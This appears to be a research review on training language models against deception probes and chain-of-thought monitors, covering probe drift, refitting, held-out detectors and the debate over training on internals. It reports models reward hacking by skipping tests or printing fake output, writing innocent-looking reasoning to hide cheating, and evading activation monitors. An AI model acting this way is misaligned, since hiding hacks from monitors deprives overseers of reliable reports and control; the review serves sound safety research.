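*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compares frozen probes, probes that continue to learn after each model update, and probes refitted from scratch after each update. Researchers at ETH Zurich and in Tübingen used the probes as the only signal about which behaviour they wanted, and let gradients flow through them into the model. A KL penalty kept the model's behaviour on ordinary requests close to the original.

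To study harmfulness, they used a version of Llama 3 8B whose ability to refuse had been removed, and Mistral 7B, which was never trained to refuse. With frozen probes, the training loss fell to zero, but the models kept complying with harmful requests and scored above 0.40 on StrongREJECT, which rates harmfulness from 0 to 1. With updated probes, the harmfulness score fell much further, and the models did almost as well as before on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. Refitting the probes from scratch gave similar results.

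The frozen probe failed because the activations for harmful and benign responses both moved in the direction that lowered the score, until even the harmful ones were below the threshold. The two groups remained separate, and a new linear probe had an AUC of 0.88 on the trained Mistral model and 0.90 on the trained Llama model, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training. Strategic classification theory predicts this kind of damage, which retraining the probe can repair, when manipulation costs are equal for both groups. The costs probably were nearly equal here, since the loss pushed down the scores of all responses and the activations could move without any change in the text.

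The updated probes eventually pointed up to 90 degrees away from the original one. Each refit used the same 750 harmful and 750 benign texts, with new activations from the current model. Refitting this way can correct for changes in how the model represents a given text, which the Price equation counts as transmission. But it adds no examples of new kinds of harmful response, so it misses some of the effects of selection. The unchanged labels may have acted as a stable signal.

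The harmless responses were often not what a developer would want. At most 1% of them were explicit refusals. One model answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. Many other responses were disrupted text, particularly from Mistral. The probes provided a training signal for what to avoid, but none for what a good answer would be.

The results for honesty were better. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B against dishonesty probes and tested it on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model under pressure contradicts its stated beliefs. Its honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe and to 0.75 with 16. Its answers stayed coherent, and new linear probes could still detect dishonesty with an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99 on examples like those they were fitted on. On the MASK responses, new probes reached only about 0.7, but probes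 on the original model had done little better.

This is good evidence that refitting can turn an evaded probe into a useful training signal. But it is a favourable case, because nothing in training rewarded misbehaviour. When misbehaviour earns more reward, as in Wong and colleagues' coding task, training may keep pushing the policy to evade the probe after each refit. Training was also short, with 50 updates for harmfulness and 30 for honesty.

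### Can a probe fail when nothing pushes against it?

Training can change a model's activations even if no detector is involved. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that probes matched to a model still in training fell to near chance within 1,500 further steps. Mapping the new activations back onto the old ones restored the probes' performance, which shows that the information was still there. A rotation recovered about half of the lost performance, and full recovery also required stretching the activations in some directions. The paper concludes that anyone who monitors a model during training has to recalibrate the probes as the model changes.

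Probes can also survive substantial further training, according to *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026). The study applied probes from four base models, unchanged, to two successors of each, one distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and one that its developer tuned to follow instructions. So representation drift can ruin a probe or leave it usable, and a developer can't tell which without testing the probe.

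Wong and colleagues attribute the drift in their experiments to the probe penalty. Chris Cundy, who studied lie detectors with Gleave, suggests instead that a model trained on its own successful hacks stops representing hacking as deceptive. A deception probe would then give hacks a lower score even if the probe had not been used in training.

To test this, Cundy measured the probe's scores on a fixed set of hacks. He also gave each model a 20-question quiz on whether it is acceptable to override an evaluation.

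| Model | Change in probe score | Quiz answers that accept overriding |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 6 of 20 |
| Reinforcement learning without a probe penalty | −0.17 | 10 of 20 |
| Reinforcement learning with a probe penalty | −0.25 | 14 of 20 |
| Fine-tuned on hacks from the probe-penalty runs | −0.27 | 12 of 20 |
| Fine-tuned on hacks that the original model wrote on request | −0.13 | 10 of 20 |

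About two thirds of the drift occurred without any penalty from the probe. Fine-tuning on the hacks from the penalized runs, with no reward and no probe, reproduced all of the drift. Even fine-tuning on hacks that the original model had been prompted to write produced about half as much.

Cundy attributes the extra drift in the penalized runs to sneakier hacks. One of his examples from those runs prints plausible-looking test output, while one from an unpenalized run includes a comment labeling the code as a placeholder. He chose these examples by hand. The quiz is also short, so a difference of two or three answers means little.

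Cundy's account doesn't cover some of Wong and colleagues' evidence. The scores also drifted in runs where the policy had few or no hacks to learn from. Drift was largest, at −0.62 on average, in the rare runs where the policy ended up writing useless code to avoid the penalty. One such response, which only printed "Hello, world!", scored 0.70 lower on the trained model's activations than on the original model's, a drop that a change of opinion about hacking can't easily explain.

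Screening also prevented drift, even though some of the policies still learned to hack. If learning from hacks were enough to cause drift, drift should have appeared in those runs too. Cundy's account could still be right, because the only hacks left in those runs already scored below the threshold, so their scores had less room to fall.

The two sides also disagree about what the location of the drift means. The drift was concentrated around layer 22, which the probe read, and scores rose only slightly at layers 27 and 35. Wong and colleagues take this concentration as a sign that the policy was responding to the probe. Cundy replies that the signal for deception was already strongest at layer 22, so a real change in the model's view should show up most clearly there. He also found a large shift at layer 27, which no probe monitored during training, and the shift was similar in models trained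 without a probe penalty.

Both may be partly right, because under the policy gradient the penalty could influence the activations only by changing which texts the policy learned to produce. Cundy's fine-tuning result fits this, since the texts alone were enough to reproduce the drift. The penalty still mattered because it determined which texts became common. In runs without hacking, these may have been honest or useless programs whose activations moved away from the probe's direction as the policy learned them. If so, drift is a side effect of selecting some texts over others, and a stronger penalty can increase it without the policy learning to hide anything.

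Cundy agrees with Wong and colleagues that developers should check whether a probe still works after training against it, whatever the cause of any failure. But the right repair depends on why the probe failed. If the activations have only moved, refitting the probe on the same labelled examples should restore it. If the model no longer treats hacking as deceptive, a refitted probe could detect deception perfectly and still give hacks a low score. The developer would then need a probe for hacking itself, fitted to examples that someone has checked by running the code.

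## Does it help to hide detectors, use several, or keep some out of training?

Refitting a probe repairs it after a policy has learned its weaknesses. A developer might prefer to stop the policy from learning them, by keeping the probe secret, switching between several probes or leaving some out of training. Strategic classification theory has results on secrecy and switching, but they only partly apply to training.

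### When secrecy backfires

Hardt and colleagues assumed that everyone knows the classifier, because secrets leak. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, study secrets that leak only partly. The designer chooses a classifier *f* that would work well if everyone knew it, but doesn't publish it. Agents see some examples of other people's features and the verdicts *f* gave them. From these they learn an estimate, *f̂*, and they change their own features to satisfy the estimate. The price of opacity is what this does to the designer's error rate:

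price of opacity = error when agents respond to *f̂* − error when agents respond to *f*

If the price is positive, the designer would do better to publish the rule.

In the earlier college example, a published threshold of 0.7 made no mistakes, because exactly the qualified applicants could reach it. Suppose the college keeps the threshold secret and applicants believe it is 0.65. Those with natural scores between 0.45 and 0.65 raise them to 0.65, and those between 0.65 and 0.7 think they already pass. The college rejects them all, including every qualified applicant below 0.7, so its error rate rises from 0 to 20%. The real and believed thresholds disagree about only 5% of natural scores, but the mistaken belief changes the outcome for 20% of applicants. Overestimating the threshold does less harm. If applicants believe it is 0.75, only those between 0.5 and 0.55 give up, and the error rate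 is 5%.

Ghalme and colleagues call the people whose outcome changes the enlargement set. They prove that the price of opacity is positive if

share of people in the enlargement set > 2 × error when agents know *f*

Secrecy can correct only the mistakes that the published rule would make. If the enlargement set contains more than twice as many people as the published rule misjudges, secrecy must create more mistakes than it corrects.

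They also simulated applicants gaming a lender that used Hardt and colleagues' algorithm, with data from 20,222 loan requests on the lending site Prosper. Keeping the classifier secret raised the lender's error rate by about 9 percentage points when applicants saw few examples, and by about 4 points even when each saw 4,096.

Hiding the rule can also reduce errors. If the college had ignored gaming and set its threshold at 0.5, its error rate would be 20% with the rule published. With the rule hidden, applicants who believed the threshold was 0.45 would aim too low, and the college would make no errors.

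### Revealing part of the rule

A designer can also reveal only part of the rule. In *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024), agents start with shared beliefs about which classifier the designer uses, and the designer can truthfully rule some out.

One of their examples has two applicants, an unqualified one with a score of 0 and a qualified one with a score of 0.4. An applicant gains 1 by passing and loses the amount by which they raise their score. The threshold is 0.5, but the applicants think it has a 20% chance of being 0.1, a 10% chance of being 0.5 and a 70% chance of being 0.7.

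| What the designer reveals | Unqualified applicant | Qualified applicant |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold is 0.5 | Moves to 0.5 and passes | Moves to 0.5 and passes |
| Nothing | Moves to 0.7 and passes | Moves to 0.7 and passes |
| The threshold isn't 0.7 | Moves to 0.1 and fails | Moves to 0.5 and passes |

Once the designer rules out 0.7, both applicants think a score of 0.1 has a two-thirds chance of passing. Raising the score enough to be certain of passing would cost the unqualified applicant another 0.4, which is more than the extra one-third chance is worth, but it would cost the qualified applicant only another 0.1.

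Finding the best partial disclosure is NP-hard if agents' beliefs can take any form. For thresholds like these, Cohen and colleagues prove that publishing the whole rule leads to the fewest rejections of qualified people, and that revealing nothing never lets through more unqualified people than publishing does.

### Choosing a rule at random

A designer can publish everything and still leave agents uncertain by making the verdict partly random. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives an example in which half the applicants are unqualified and have a feature of 1, while the other half are qualified and have a feature of 2, the maximum. Acceptance adds 1 to an applicant's utility, and moving from 1 to 2 subtracts 0.5. If the designer accepts only applicants at 2, everyone moves there and accuracy is 50%. No other fixed rule does better.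 If the designer instead accepts everyone at 2 and each applicant at 1 with probability 0.5, moving adds only 0.5 to the chance of acceptance. That gain only offsets the utility lost by moving, so nobody moves and accuracy rises to 75%.

The designer will be tempted to abandon this rule. Since nobody moved, everyone at 1 is unqualified, and rejecting them all would give perfect accuracy. Braverman and Garg prove that, for a single feature and well-behaved costs, any random rule more accurate than the best fixed one creates the same temptation. The lower weight that Frankel and Kartik recommend also works only if the designer can resist using the data fully. Braverman and Garg suggest adding noise to the features instead, because committing to collect less precise information is easier than committing to ignore information one already has.

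Another way to randomize is to pick one of several detectors at random. Suppose that passing adds 1 to the payoff, evading each of two detectors subtracts 0.6, and a coin toss decides which detector applies. If the detectors require different changes, evading one adds 0.5 on average, for a net loss of 0.1, and evading both gives a net loss of 0.2. If one change evades both, the net gain is 0.4.

*Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) gives a more general version of this result. If two classifiers are equally good but imperfect, and no response is a best response to both, choosing between them at random works better than using either alone. The proof assumes that a classifier makes the most mistakes when agents respond to exactly that classifier. This assumption is plausible if only unqualified agents change their features, but it fails for the college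 with a threshold of 0.7, because that college depends on qualified applicants knowing what to aim for.

### What training reveals about a probe

Applying these results to probes is an inference. A probe that sets rewards is never hidden from training, because every reward gives some information about it. Keeping its weights secret makes no difference to the policy gradient, which doesn't use them. A run with 12,800 responses, each marked pass or fail, supplies about three times as many examples as the best-informed loan applicants had. A penalty proportional to the probe's score provides even more information.

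The argument for openness doesn't apply well to probes either. Secrecy hurt the college because qualified applicants had to inflate their scores and didn't know by how much. Developers usually fit a probe so that honest responses pass unchanged, which makes their situation more like that of the college with a threshold of 0.5, which benefited from applicants' ignorance. Cundy and Gleave's results are consistent with this, since their policies lied less when the reward model had less information about what the detector missed.

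Choosing a probe at random for each response adds little secrecy. Over thousands of responses, a policy learns from the average penalty, much as if every probe had scored every response. Several probes can still help, but only if evading one doesn't also evade the others.

A probe kept out of training reveals nothing about itself to the training process as long as its result doesn't affect the model. In practice, developers test a model to decide whether to keep it, so the result does affect which model they end up with.

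### Keeping the cleanest of ten runs

Suppose a developer trains ten models with different settings and then runs a held-out probe on 1,000 answers from each.

| Type of model | Number of models | Answers flagged per model |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 2 | 10 and 12 |
| Lies in ways the probe detects | 7 | 200 to 600 |
| Lies in ways the probe misses | 1 | 6 |

Picking a model without testing gives a 20% chance of an honest one and a 10% chance of an undetected liar. If the developer discards every model with more than 20 flags and picks one of the rest at random, these chances rise to 67% and 33%. *When should we train against a scheming monitor* derives the same effect with a formula. Removing the models a monitor catches increases both the share of aligned models, which have the goals their developers intended, and the share of models that deceive the monitor. In this example, keeping the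 model with the fewest flags is worse than picking at random from the remaining models, because false alarms give the honest models slightly more flags than the undetected liar.

If a developer chooses one of ten models by its result on a probe, that result is no longer independent evidence about the chosen model, even if the probe never affected a reward. The choice can convey at most log₂(10), or about 3.3, bits of information about the probe, while 12,800 pass-or-fail rewards can convey up to 12,800 bits. The total grows if the developer bases the next ten runs on the chosen model's settings and selects again.

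Statisticians face a similar problem when they reuse test data. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) presents a method for reusing a test set safely by letting analysts consult it only through an algorithm. The guarantee depends on being able to record everything that passes between the analyst and the test set in a short description. It protects against conclusions that fit only one particular sample. In the ten-run example, this method or testing new answers would help if a dishonest model had looked clean by luck on those 1,000 answers, but not if it told a kind of lie that the probe always misses.

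Selecting on a test is still very different from training on it, as MacDermott argues in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*. In his example, 10% of training ideas produce an aligned model. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. A developer who tries ideas at random until a model passes has a 50% chance of getting an aligned one. If training penalizes failing the test, MacDermott expects the chance to stay near 10%, because he assumes a misaligned model needs only a small change to pass.

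A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, objects that the attempts aren't independent. The same people come up with the ideas, so each failure is also evidence that their whole approach is weak. Suppose there is a 50% chance that 20% of the ideas work and a 50% chance that none do, which still averages 10%. If nine models fail and the tenth passes, the tenth has about a 21% chance of being aligned. The reply adds that training on a test can be better if it makes aligned models common enough to make up for weakening the test.

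### One probe or ten

In their toxicity experiments, Wehner and Fritz tested ensembles of ten probes as well as single ones. They fitted each probe to a different set of 500 replies from Gemma-3-1B, a small model without alignment training. In the ensemble versions, they used the ten probes' average score to choose the pairs for DPO, and in fine-tuning they alternated which probe supplied the loss term. They also kept two probes out of training and fitted two new ones to each trained model.

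| Training | Toxic replies per 100 | AUC, training probes | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier | 11 | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe | 14 | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes | 15 | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning, no probe | 38 | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, one probe | 35 | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Fine-tuning, ten probes | 35 | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

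Before training, 22–23% of replies were toxic. All three versions of DPO reduced toxicity, but afterwards it was hardest to detect in the model trained without a probe's scores.

Wehner and Fritz's explanation, that learning from probe scores encourages a model to keep the features the probe reads, is incomplete. DPO trains only on pairs of texts, whether a probe or a classifier chose them, so any real difference in the results must come from which pairs each selects. A probe picks replies that differ in something the model already represents simply, and learning to prefer one reply may strengthen that representation. The experiment can't show whether the model has stopped representing its replies as toxic or has only stopped writing toxic ones.

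Wehner and Fritz conclude that ensembles offer marginal improvements and are largely unnecessary if developers can retrain a probe. The fine-tuning results support this, since ten probes did no better than one, but the DPO results don't. With DPO, going from one probe to ten raised the AUC of held-out probes from 0.938 to 0.994, which they describe as a 90% reduction in error. The AUC of retrained probes improved almost as much, so retraining alone didn't close the gap.

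With one run per version and 100 test prompts, the results are inconclusive, and a difference of three or four toxic replies could easily be due to chance. Toxic replies were also rare after DPO, which makes AUC harder to measure precisely.

These experiments put mild pressure on the probes. Researchers have also trained models specifically to evade activation monitors, and the models succeeded, even against monitors kept out of training.

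### When two detectors share blind spots

Wehner and Fritz report an average cosine similarity of 0.25 between their probes' weights, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular, and take this as evidence that the probes are diverse. But when gradients flow through the probes, even this much overlap means that training against some probes can lower the scores of others. Suppose all the probes have weights of the same length and give a response a score of 0.9, and training makes the smallest change to the activations that lowers one probe's score to 0.1. A held-out probe's score then falls to 0.75. If training lowers the scores of ten probes to 0.1 at once, the held-out score falls to about 0.23, because the activations move mostly in the direction that all the probes share. Adding probes of the same kind to training therefore makes a held-out probe of that kind less independent.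 Its lower score may reflect a real improvement or a way of evading all the probes.

Training against one kind of detector can also weaken other kinds. In *Held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained*, researchers at Aether Research trained Qwen3-8B on programming tasks that it could pass by hard-coding the expected answers. They penalized it using either a probe or another language model as a monitor, and tracked other monitors that played no part in training. Training against a probe made the language-model monitors worse at distinguishing hacks from honest code, perhaps more than it affected the other probe. Training against a strong language-model monitor improved most of the others. The probes read a frozen copy of the model, so these changes came from the text the trained model wrote.

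In one run, the policy began to praise its own code constantly, whether or not the code was honest. A strong monitor kept out of training then scored honest code as more suspicious, and its AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.810. More often, held-out monitors gave hacks lower suspicion scores but could still distinguish them from honest code, so a new threshold would have restored much of the monitors' value. These results come from one model, one environment and few runs per condition, and some of the estimates are very uncertain.

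*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* identifies two ways a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, can come to look safe even when the monitor used in training sees only its final answers. A model that learns to make its answers look safe may generalize and do the same with its reasoning. Safe-looking reasoning can also make safe-looking answers more likely, in which case training reinforces both.

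A held-out detector is a useful check only if it catches lies that the training detector misses. If both detectors catch the same 800 of 1,000 lies, the held-out detector catches none of the 200 that the training detector misses.

| Lies that both miss | Held-out detector's TPR on all lies | Its TPR on the 200 lies the training detector misses |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80% | 80% |
| 150 | 80% | 25% |
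| 200 | 80% | 0% |

If a policy learns to evade the training detector, nearly all its remaining lies will be the kind that detector misses, so the last column matters far more than the overall TPR. A developer can estimate that column's value before training by running both detectors on the same labelled lies, but must recheck it afterwards because the policy may have learned new kinds of lie.

Detectors fitted to different examples may still share blind spots. Two probes fitted to lies that models told on instruction would probably both miss many of the spontaneous lies in Hollinsworth and colleagues' tests, even if the probes' weights were very different. Checking answers against known facts, or code against hidden tests, is more likely to catch what the probes miss. In MacDermott's example, adding a second test with the same accuracy and independent errors would raise the chance that a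 model passing both is aligned from 50% to 90%, but a second test that made the same errors as the first would leave it at 50%.

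## Should probes be used in training at all?

Known facts and hidden tests can show that an answer is false or that a program cheats, but not whether a model behaves well only because it thinks someone is watching. Many safety researchers hope to answer such questions by reading activations. Some conclude that nobody should train on these readings, because a probe used in training may stop working as a test.

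### The most forbidden technique

Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, gave the rule its best-known wording. Developers may train on a model's output, but never on the method that produced it or on the findings of techniques used to analyse that method. Developers use these techniques to detect misbehaviour, and training on the findings teaches the model to defeat the techniques.

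Mowshowitz expects a policy to cheat at first and get caught. With a little training against the monitor it stops cheating, and with much more it learns to cheat undetected, which earns the most reward but is harder to learn. Early success would therefore not show that the policy will stay honest. In the earlier example of a policy with three strategies, a short training run could likewise make the policy honest and a longer one could make it evasive.

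The rule also covers indirect pressure. Suppose developers keep a monitor out of the reward but fix every training task in which it catches the model cheating. The remaining opportunities to cheat are those the monitor misses. OpenAI researchers raised this possibility about their own work, though they had found no evidence of it.

Taken literally, this rule would make a monitor almost useless, because even discarding a model that fails a test affects which model the developer releases. The rule makes more sense as advice to use a test sparingly. Choosing one of ten models by a probe's results reveals far less about the probe than giving thousands of rewards based on it. Mowshowitz himself calls this kind of optimization pressure "precious" and tells developers to use it wisely.

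### Keeping a test in reserve

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, takes the narrower position that developers should hold back at least one measure and train on nothing remotely similar to it. He sees no strong principled reason to train on outputs but not on other measures, because good behaviour in training is itself only a proxy for good behaviour when the stakes are high. He thinks the chain of thought is the best candidate to hold back, and would prefer to hold back several measures.

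Kokotajlo accepts using a probe in the reward as long as an unrelated test remains. It is hard to judge whether a test is unrelated, because detectors fitted to different data can still miss the same cases.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), where CoT stands for chain of thought, also recommends dividing the available measures between training and evaluation, but it is more open to using them in training. It argues that a model may find honesty easier to learn than evading several strong and varied detectors at once. It favours using them against sloppy work and reward hacking, and says that developers should probably not deploy a model they catch scheming. Critics reply that these everyday uses are the most worrying, because training against minor faults could leave developers without a reliable detector when they need evidence of a serious one.

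### The case for finding out

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind and co-wrote Wong and colleagues' study, argues in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) that nobody yet knows whether using model internals in training would make advanced AI safer, and that researchers should find out. Reading a model's activations might let developers reward things that its behaviour doesn't reveal, such as doing the right thing for the right reason.

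Nanda also sees a double standard. All training optimizes an imperfect measure of what developers want. Developers conventionally accept this for outputs and avoid it for the chain of thought, but he knows of no principle that rules it out for activations.

John Wentworth avoids the double standard by objecting to training on outputs as well as on internals. He argues that rewarding outputs that look good already hides the remaining problems. Bronson Schoen, replying to Nanda, defends treating the two differently. He argues that a developer who trains on behaviour can still check the chain of thought, and one who trains on the chain of thought can still check the activations. If training on activations makes the bad signs disappear, the developer has no deeper level to check.

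Nanda answers that activations can be tested in many ways, so if linear probes fail, nonlinear probes or probes for other concepts may still work. He also doubts that interpretability is ready to serve as the final test, since he doesn't trust any existing lie detector. His doubt weakens the case for banning probes from training, because the ban would have less to protect, but it also weakens the case for training on those detectors.

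Schoen also worries about the burden of proof, because he expects companies to adopt any useful technique unless someone has already shown that it causes obfuscation. Nanda thinks outside researchers could easily test for this, but would also have to show that the damaged tool mattered.

Nanda was confident that the research is harmless partly because probes seemed hard to add to the training systems of leading companies. When a commenter questioned this, Nanda conceded that using a probe only for rewards would be "fairly annoying rather than very annoying". A reply estimated that the change would take a few days at most. The difficulty would therefore do little to stop companies from using the technique if it turns out to be useful.

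The same discussion compared probes to reward models, which many companies have used without obvious harm to interpretability. A reward model with a linear final layer is much like a probe. But it usually reads the activations of a separate network that the policy can't change, so the comparison better supports using a probe on a frozen copy than on the model being trained.

### Does refitting make things worse?

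Nanda's concern about refitting probes during training conflicts with a common defence of probes. He expects that a developer who trains against a frozen probe could probably fit a new one that works afterwards. If the developer instead refits the probe every 100 steps, training pushes the model towards representations that are hard to probe at all, and other interpretability tools might fail too.

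A commenter objected that a model which has moved a concept to a new direction may keep moving it in ways that a linear probe can follow. The honesty training in Zurich and Tübingen gives this some support, because new linear probes still worked on familiar kinds of example afterward, though those runs were short. But Fel and colleagues' small network learned a nonlinear code when they kept removing a concept's linear direction. Removing a direction is a stronger intervention than penalizing a score, so the effect of refitting the probe during a long run remains unknown.

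### Goodfire's intentional design

Goodfire, the company behind the hallucination study, wants to use interpretability for more than rewards. *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposes using it to choose what a model learns from each example. It describes a text that solves arithmetic problems in pirate speech. Ordinary training on many such texts would teach a model both the arithmetic and the pirate speech.

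Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into features. For each feature, it measures how far the gradient points along the feature's direction, weights this by how active the feature is, and averages over the text. The result shows which features training on the example would strengthen. A developer, or another model following written principles, could then keep the arithmetic and reject the pirate talk.

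Deleting the pirate directions from the gradient doesn't work, because the model finds another way to express them, as Fel and colleagues' experiments with removed directions would suggest. Goodfire looks for methods that avoid "fighting backprop", the calculation that supplies the gradients. In Nanda's version of this idea, which is the most precise, an intervention has to withstand almost anything if the model can do well only by defeating it. If the model can also do well by behaving as the developer wants, defeating the intervention only has to be harder than behaving that way. This is the condition from the earlier comparison of payoffs, that the effort of evasion must outweigh the gain from misbehaviour.

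The main evidence is the hallucination study, which is encouraging but covers one training run on a task that was relatively easy to do honestly.

Critics in the discussion of Nanda's post objected that Goodfire might sell such methods to leading AI companies, which would then lose interpretability as an independent test. Nanda doubted that Goodfire planned to do this, since there are only about five possible customers and each could do the work itself. One critic asked where, if not from these sales, investors expected more than $1.2 billion in profits to come from.

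To address the loss of the test, Goodfire proposes using different tools for training and testing. Training tools need to use little compute because they run at every step. A test before release can take much longer, so Goodfire would reserve compute-intensive tools for it, such as activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about another model's activations. The company admits that its most successful tools share assumptions about how models represent concepts, which limits how independent the training and testing tools can be. It also calls all the proposed solutions hypothetical.

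Some opponents of a complete ban would still reject most proposals to train on probes. They ask how far a model could disguise the relevant features without impairing its own thinking, and how strongly training favours those features. Avoiding shutdown, for example, helps with many goals, so a model might gain much from keeping that tendency, and it might have little trouble hiding it from a linear probe. On this view, anyone who trains on a probe should first explain why the features it reads are harder to change than the misbehaviour. Few can do so, and a high AUC is not enough, because Tiwari and colleagues found a gap between a probe's features and those that drive a model's answers.

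### Evidence from written reasoning

Much of the support for a ban comes from experiments on chains of thought. In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described a reasoning model that had learned two hacks effective in nearly all its programming tasks. One ended the program before the tests could fail, and the other skipped the tests. A monitor that read the model's reasoning and actions was very good at detecting such hacks.

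The researchers then penalized the model when a monitor found signs of cheating in its reasoning. At first the model became more capable and cheated no more than before. Later it learned to cheat while writing innocent-looking reasoning. This was fairly easy because the monitor used in training saw only the reasoning. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* discusses a comment by Josh Levy, who pointed out that a monitor that also saw the actions might have made it easier to solve the problem honestly than to hide the cheating.

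*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a more recent case, a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts mistakenly applied to the model's reasoning. The run was small and didn't contribute to any released model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon.

| Measure | Change during training |
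|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Signs of hacking in the solutions | Rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks the reasoning didn't mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the fall. The first figure overstates how much a monitor would lose. Signs of hacking rose by 26%, and if the number of hacks rose by the same proportion, 100 hacks became 126. The number the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it discussed openly would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. The model still mentioned most of its hacks but apparently wrote much less about them.

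OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* examined other accidents, in which graders saw the reasoning of several models. It found no clear loss of monitorability in those models but could not exclude effects that are harder to measure. In GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training responses.

Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* found the investigation mostly reassuring but described a kind of damage it could miss. Suppose the model had mentioned a desire for power in one in 1,000 of the affected responses, and the grader had penalized only those. The model might have learned to stop mentioning that desire while its average monitorability stayed the same. A probe's AUC has the same weakness, since it can stay high even if the probe stops detecting a rare kind of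 lie.

Anthropic accidentally exposed reasoning to the reward in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and the error also affected two earlier models. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Redwood Research argues that inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward would probably have revealed the error, since about eight of them would have contained reasoning. Redwood also suggests altering the reasoning while leaving the rest of a response unchanged, to see whether the reward changes. A developer who wants to keep a probe out of training could likewise alter the probe's scores and check whether the reward changes.

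Training only on outputs, as Mowshowitz's rule requires, doesn't fully protect the reasoning either. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found that such training can make reasoning look safer than it is. The paper also introduces two countermeasures, which improved the trade-off between monitorability and task performance compared with ordinary training. Similarly, probes can drift even without a probe penalty, so a developer has to retest a held-out detector after training even if nobody has broken the rule.

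### Are probes different?

The strongest reason to expect training against a probe to differ from training against a chain-of-thought monitor is how the policy gradient works. The policy writes its chain of thought, so a reward can directly favour one wording of a plan over another, but it can't directly favour one set of activations over another when both produce the same text. Probes lose this advantage if the loss includes a term whose gradient flows through the probe.

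Developers also have more ways to replace a probe than a monitor of written reasoning. They can refit the probe, move it to another layer or hold back probes fitted to different data. If a model stops writing down a plan and works it out only in its activations, no monitor of written reasoning can recover the plan. People can also read a chain of thought directly, so making it unreliable removes a form of oversight that activations never offered.

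Each of these points has a reply. A probe penalty changes the text as well as the activations, and in Aether's experiments it made text-only monitors less accurate. Probes at other layers may miss the same lies as the probe used in training. And because people can't read activations, obfuscation there is harder to notice than in a transcript, where a person may spot something odd.

The evidence from written reasoning therefore applies best to selection, in which a policy learns to produce more of the responses that a detector happens to miss. Cundy and Gleave's policies did this even though their probe read activations from a fixed model. Written reasoning provides weaker evidence about whether a model's activations will shift for the same text.

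Research by Kaufmann and colleagues, also discussed in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, suggests when training is likely to make either kind of detector less reliable. They divide the reward into one part for the output and another for the reasoning. Reasoning became harder to monitor when the two parts conflicted. Their framework predicts no effect when the parts are unrelated, and that reasoning becomes easier to monitor when they support each other. By analogy, a probe penalty conflicts with the rest of the reward if cheating is the easiest way to pass the tests, as in Wong and colleagues' coding tasks. It conflicts much less if an honest response can satisfy both.

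### One good probe and no other check

Suppose a developer has one accurate probe for deception and no other way to detect it. Mowshowitz's rule allows the developer to use the probe only as a test. Kokotajlo's rule does too, because a probe used in training can't also be held out as a test. The two rules would differ only if the developer acquired a second, unrelated test, in which case Kokotajlo's would allow training on the probe.

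A developer who uses the probe only as a test must still decide what to do when a model fails. In MacDermott's example, only 18% of models pass, so a developer who discards the failures would need between five and six training runs on average to get one that passes. That could be too expensive for a large model, which makes it tempting to use the probe as a penalty in training instead.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* offers a compromise in which a language model describes the misbehaviour in general terms, the developer turns the description into a principle, and training teaches the principle instead of penalizing the flagged response. This should put less pressure on the detector. But a probe gives only a score, so the language model would have to recognize the deception in the text.

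Nanda's position would support an experiment on a model that nobody plans to release. The developer could train the model against a frozen probe, then fit a new probe and see whether it works. They could use old labelled examples to check whether the activations for familiar lies had moved. But they would need correct labels for the trained model's own responses to learn about new kinds of lie, and that requires another way to detect deception. The argument that probes are safer because developers can refit them therefore depends partly on having this other method, which the developer here lacks.

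People who base the decision on how easily a model can disguise a feature might allow training with a probe when honesty is easy and evasion is hard, but the developer couldn't tell afterwards whether that judgement was right. Goodfire's approach has the same problem until the developer builds a second tool for testing.

A useful second check can be small. If 5% of the answers that pass the probe are lies, a person who checks a random 60 of those answers has a 95% chance of finding at least one lie. This works only for lies that a person can recognize, so the developer would still depend on the probe to tell whether the model behaves well only when it thinks someone is watching.
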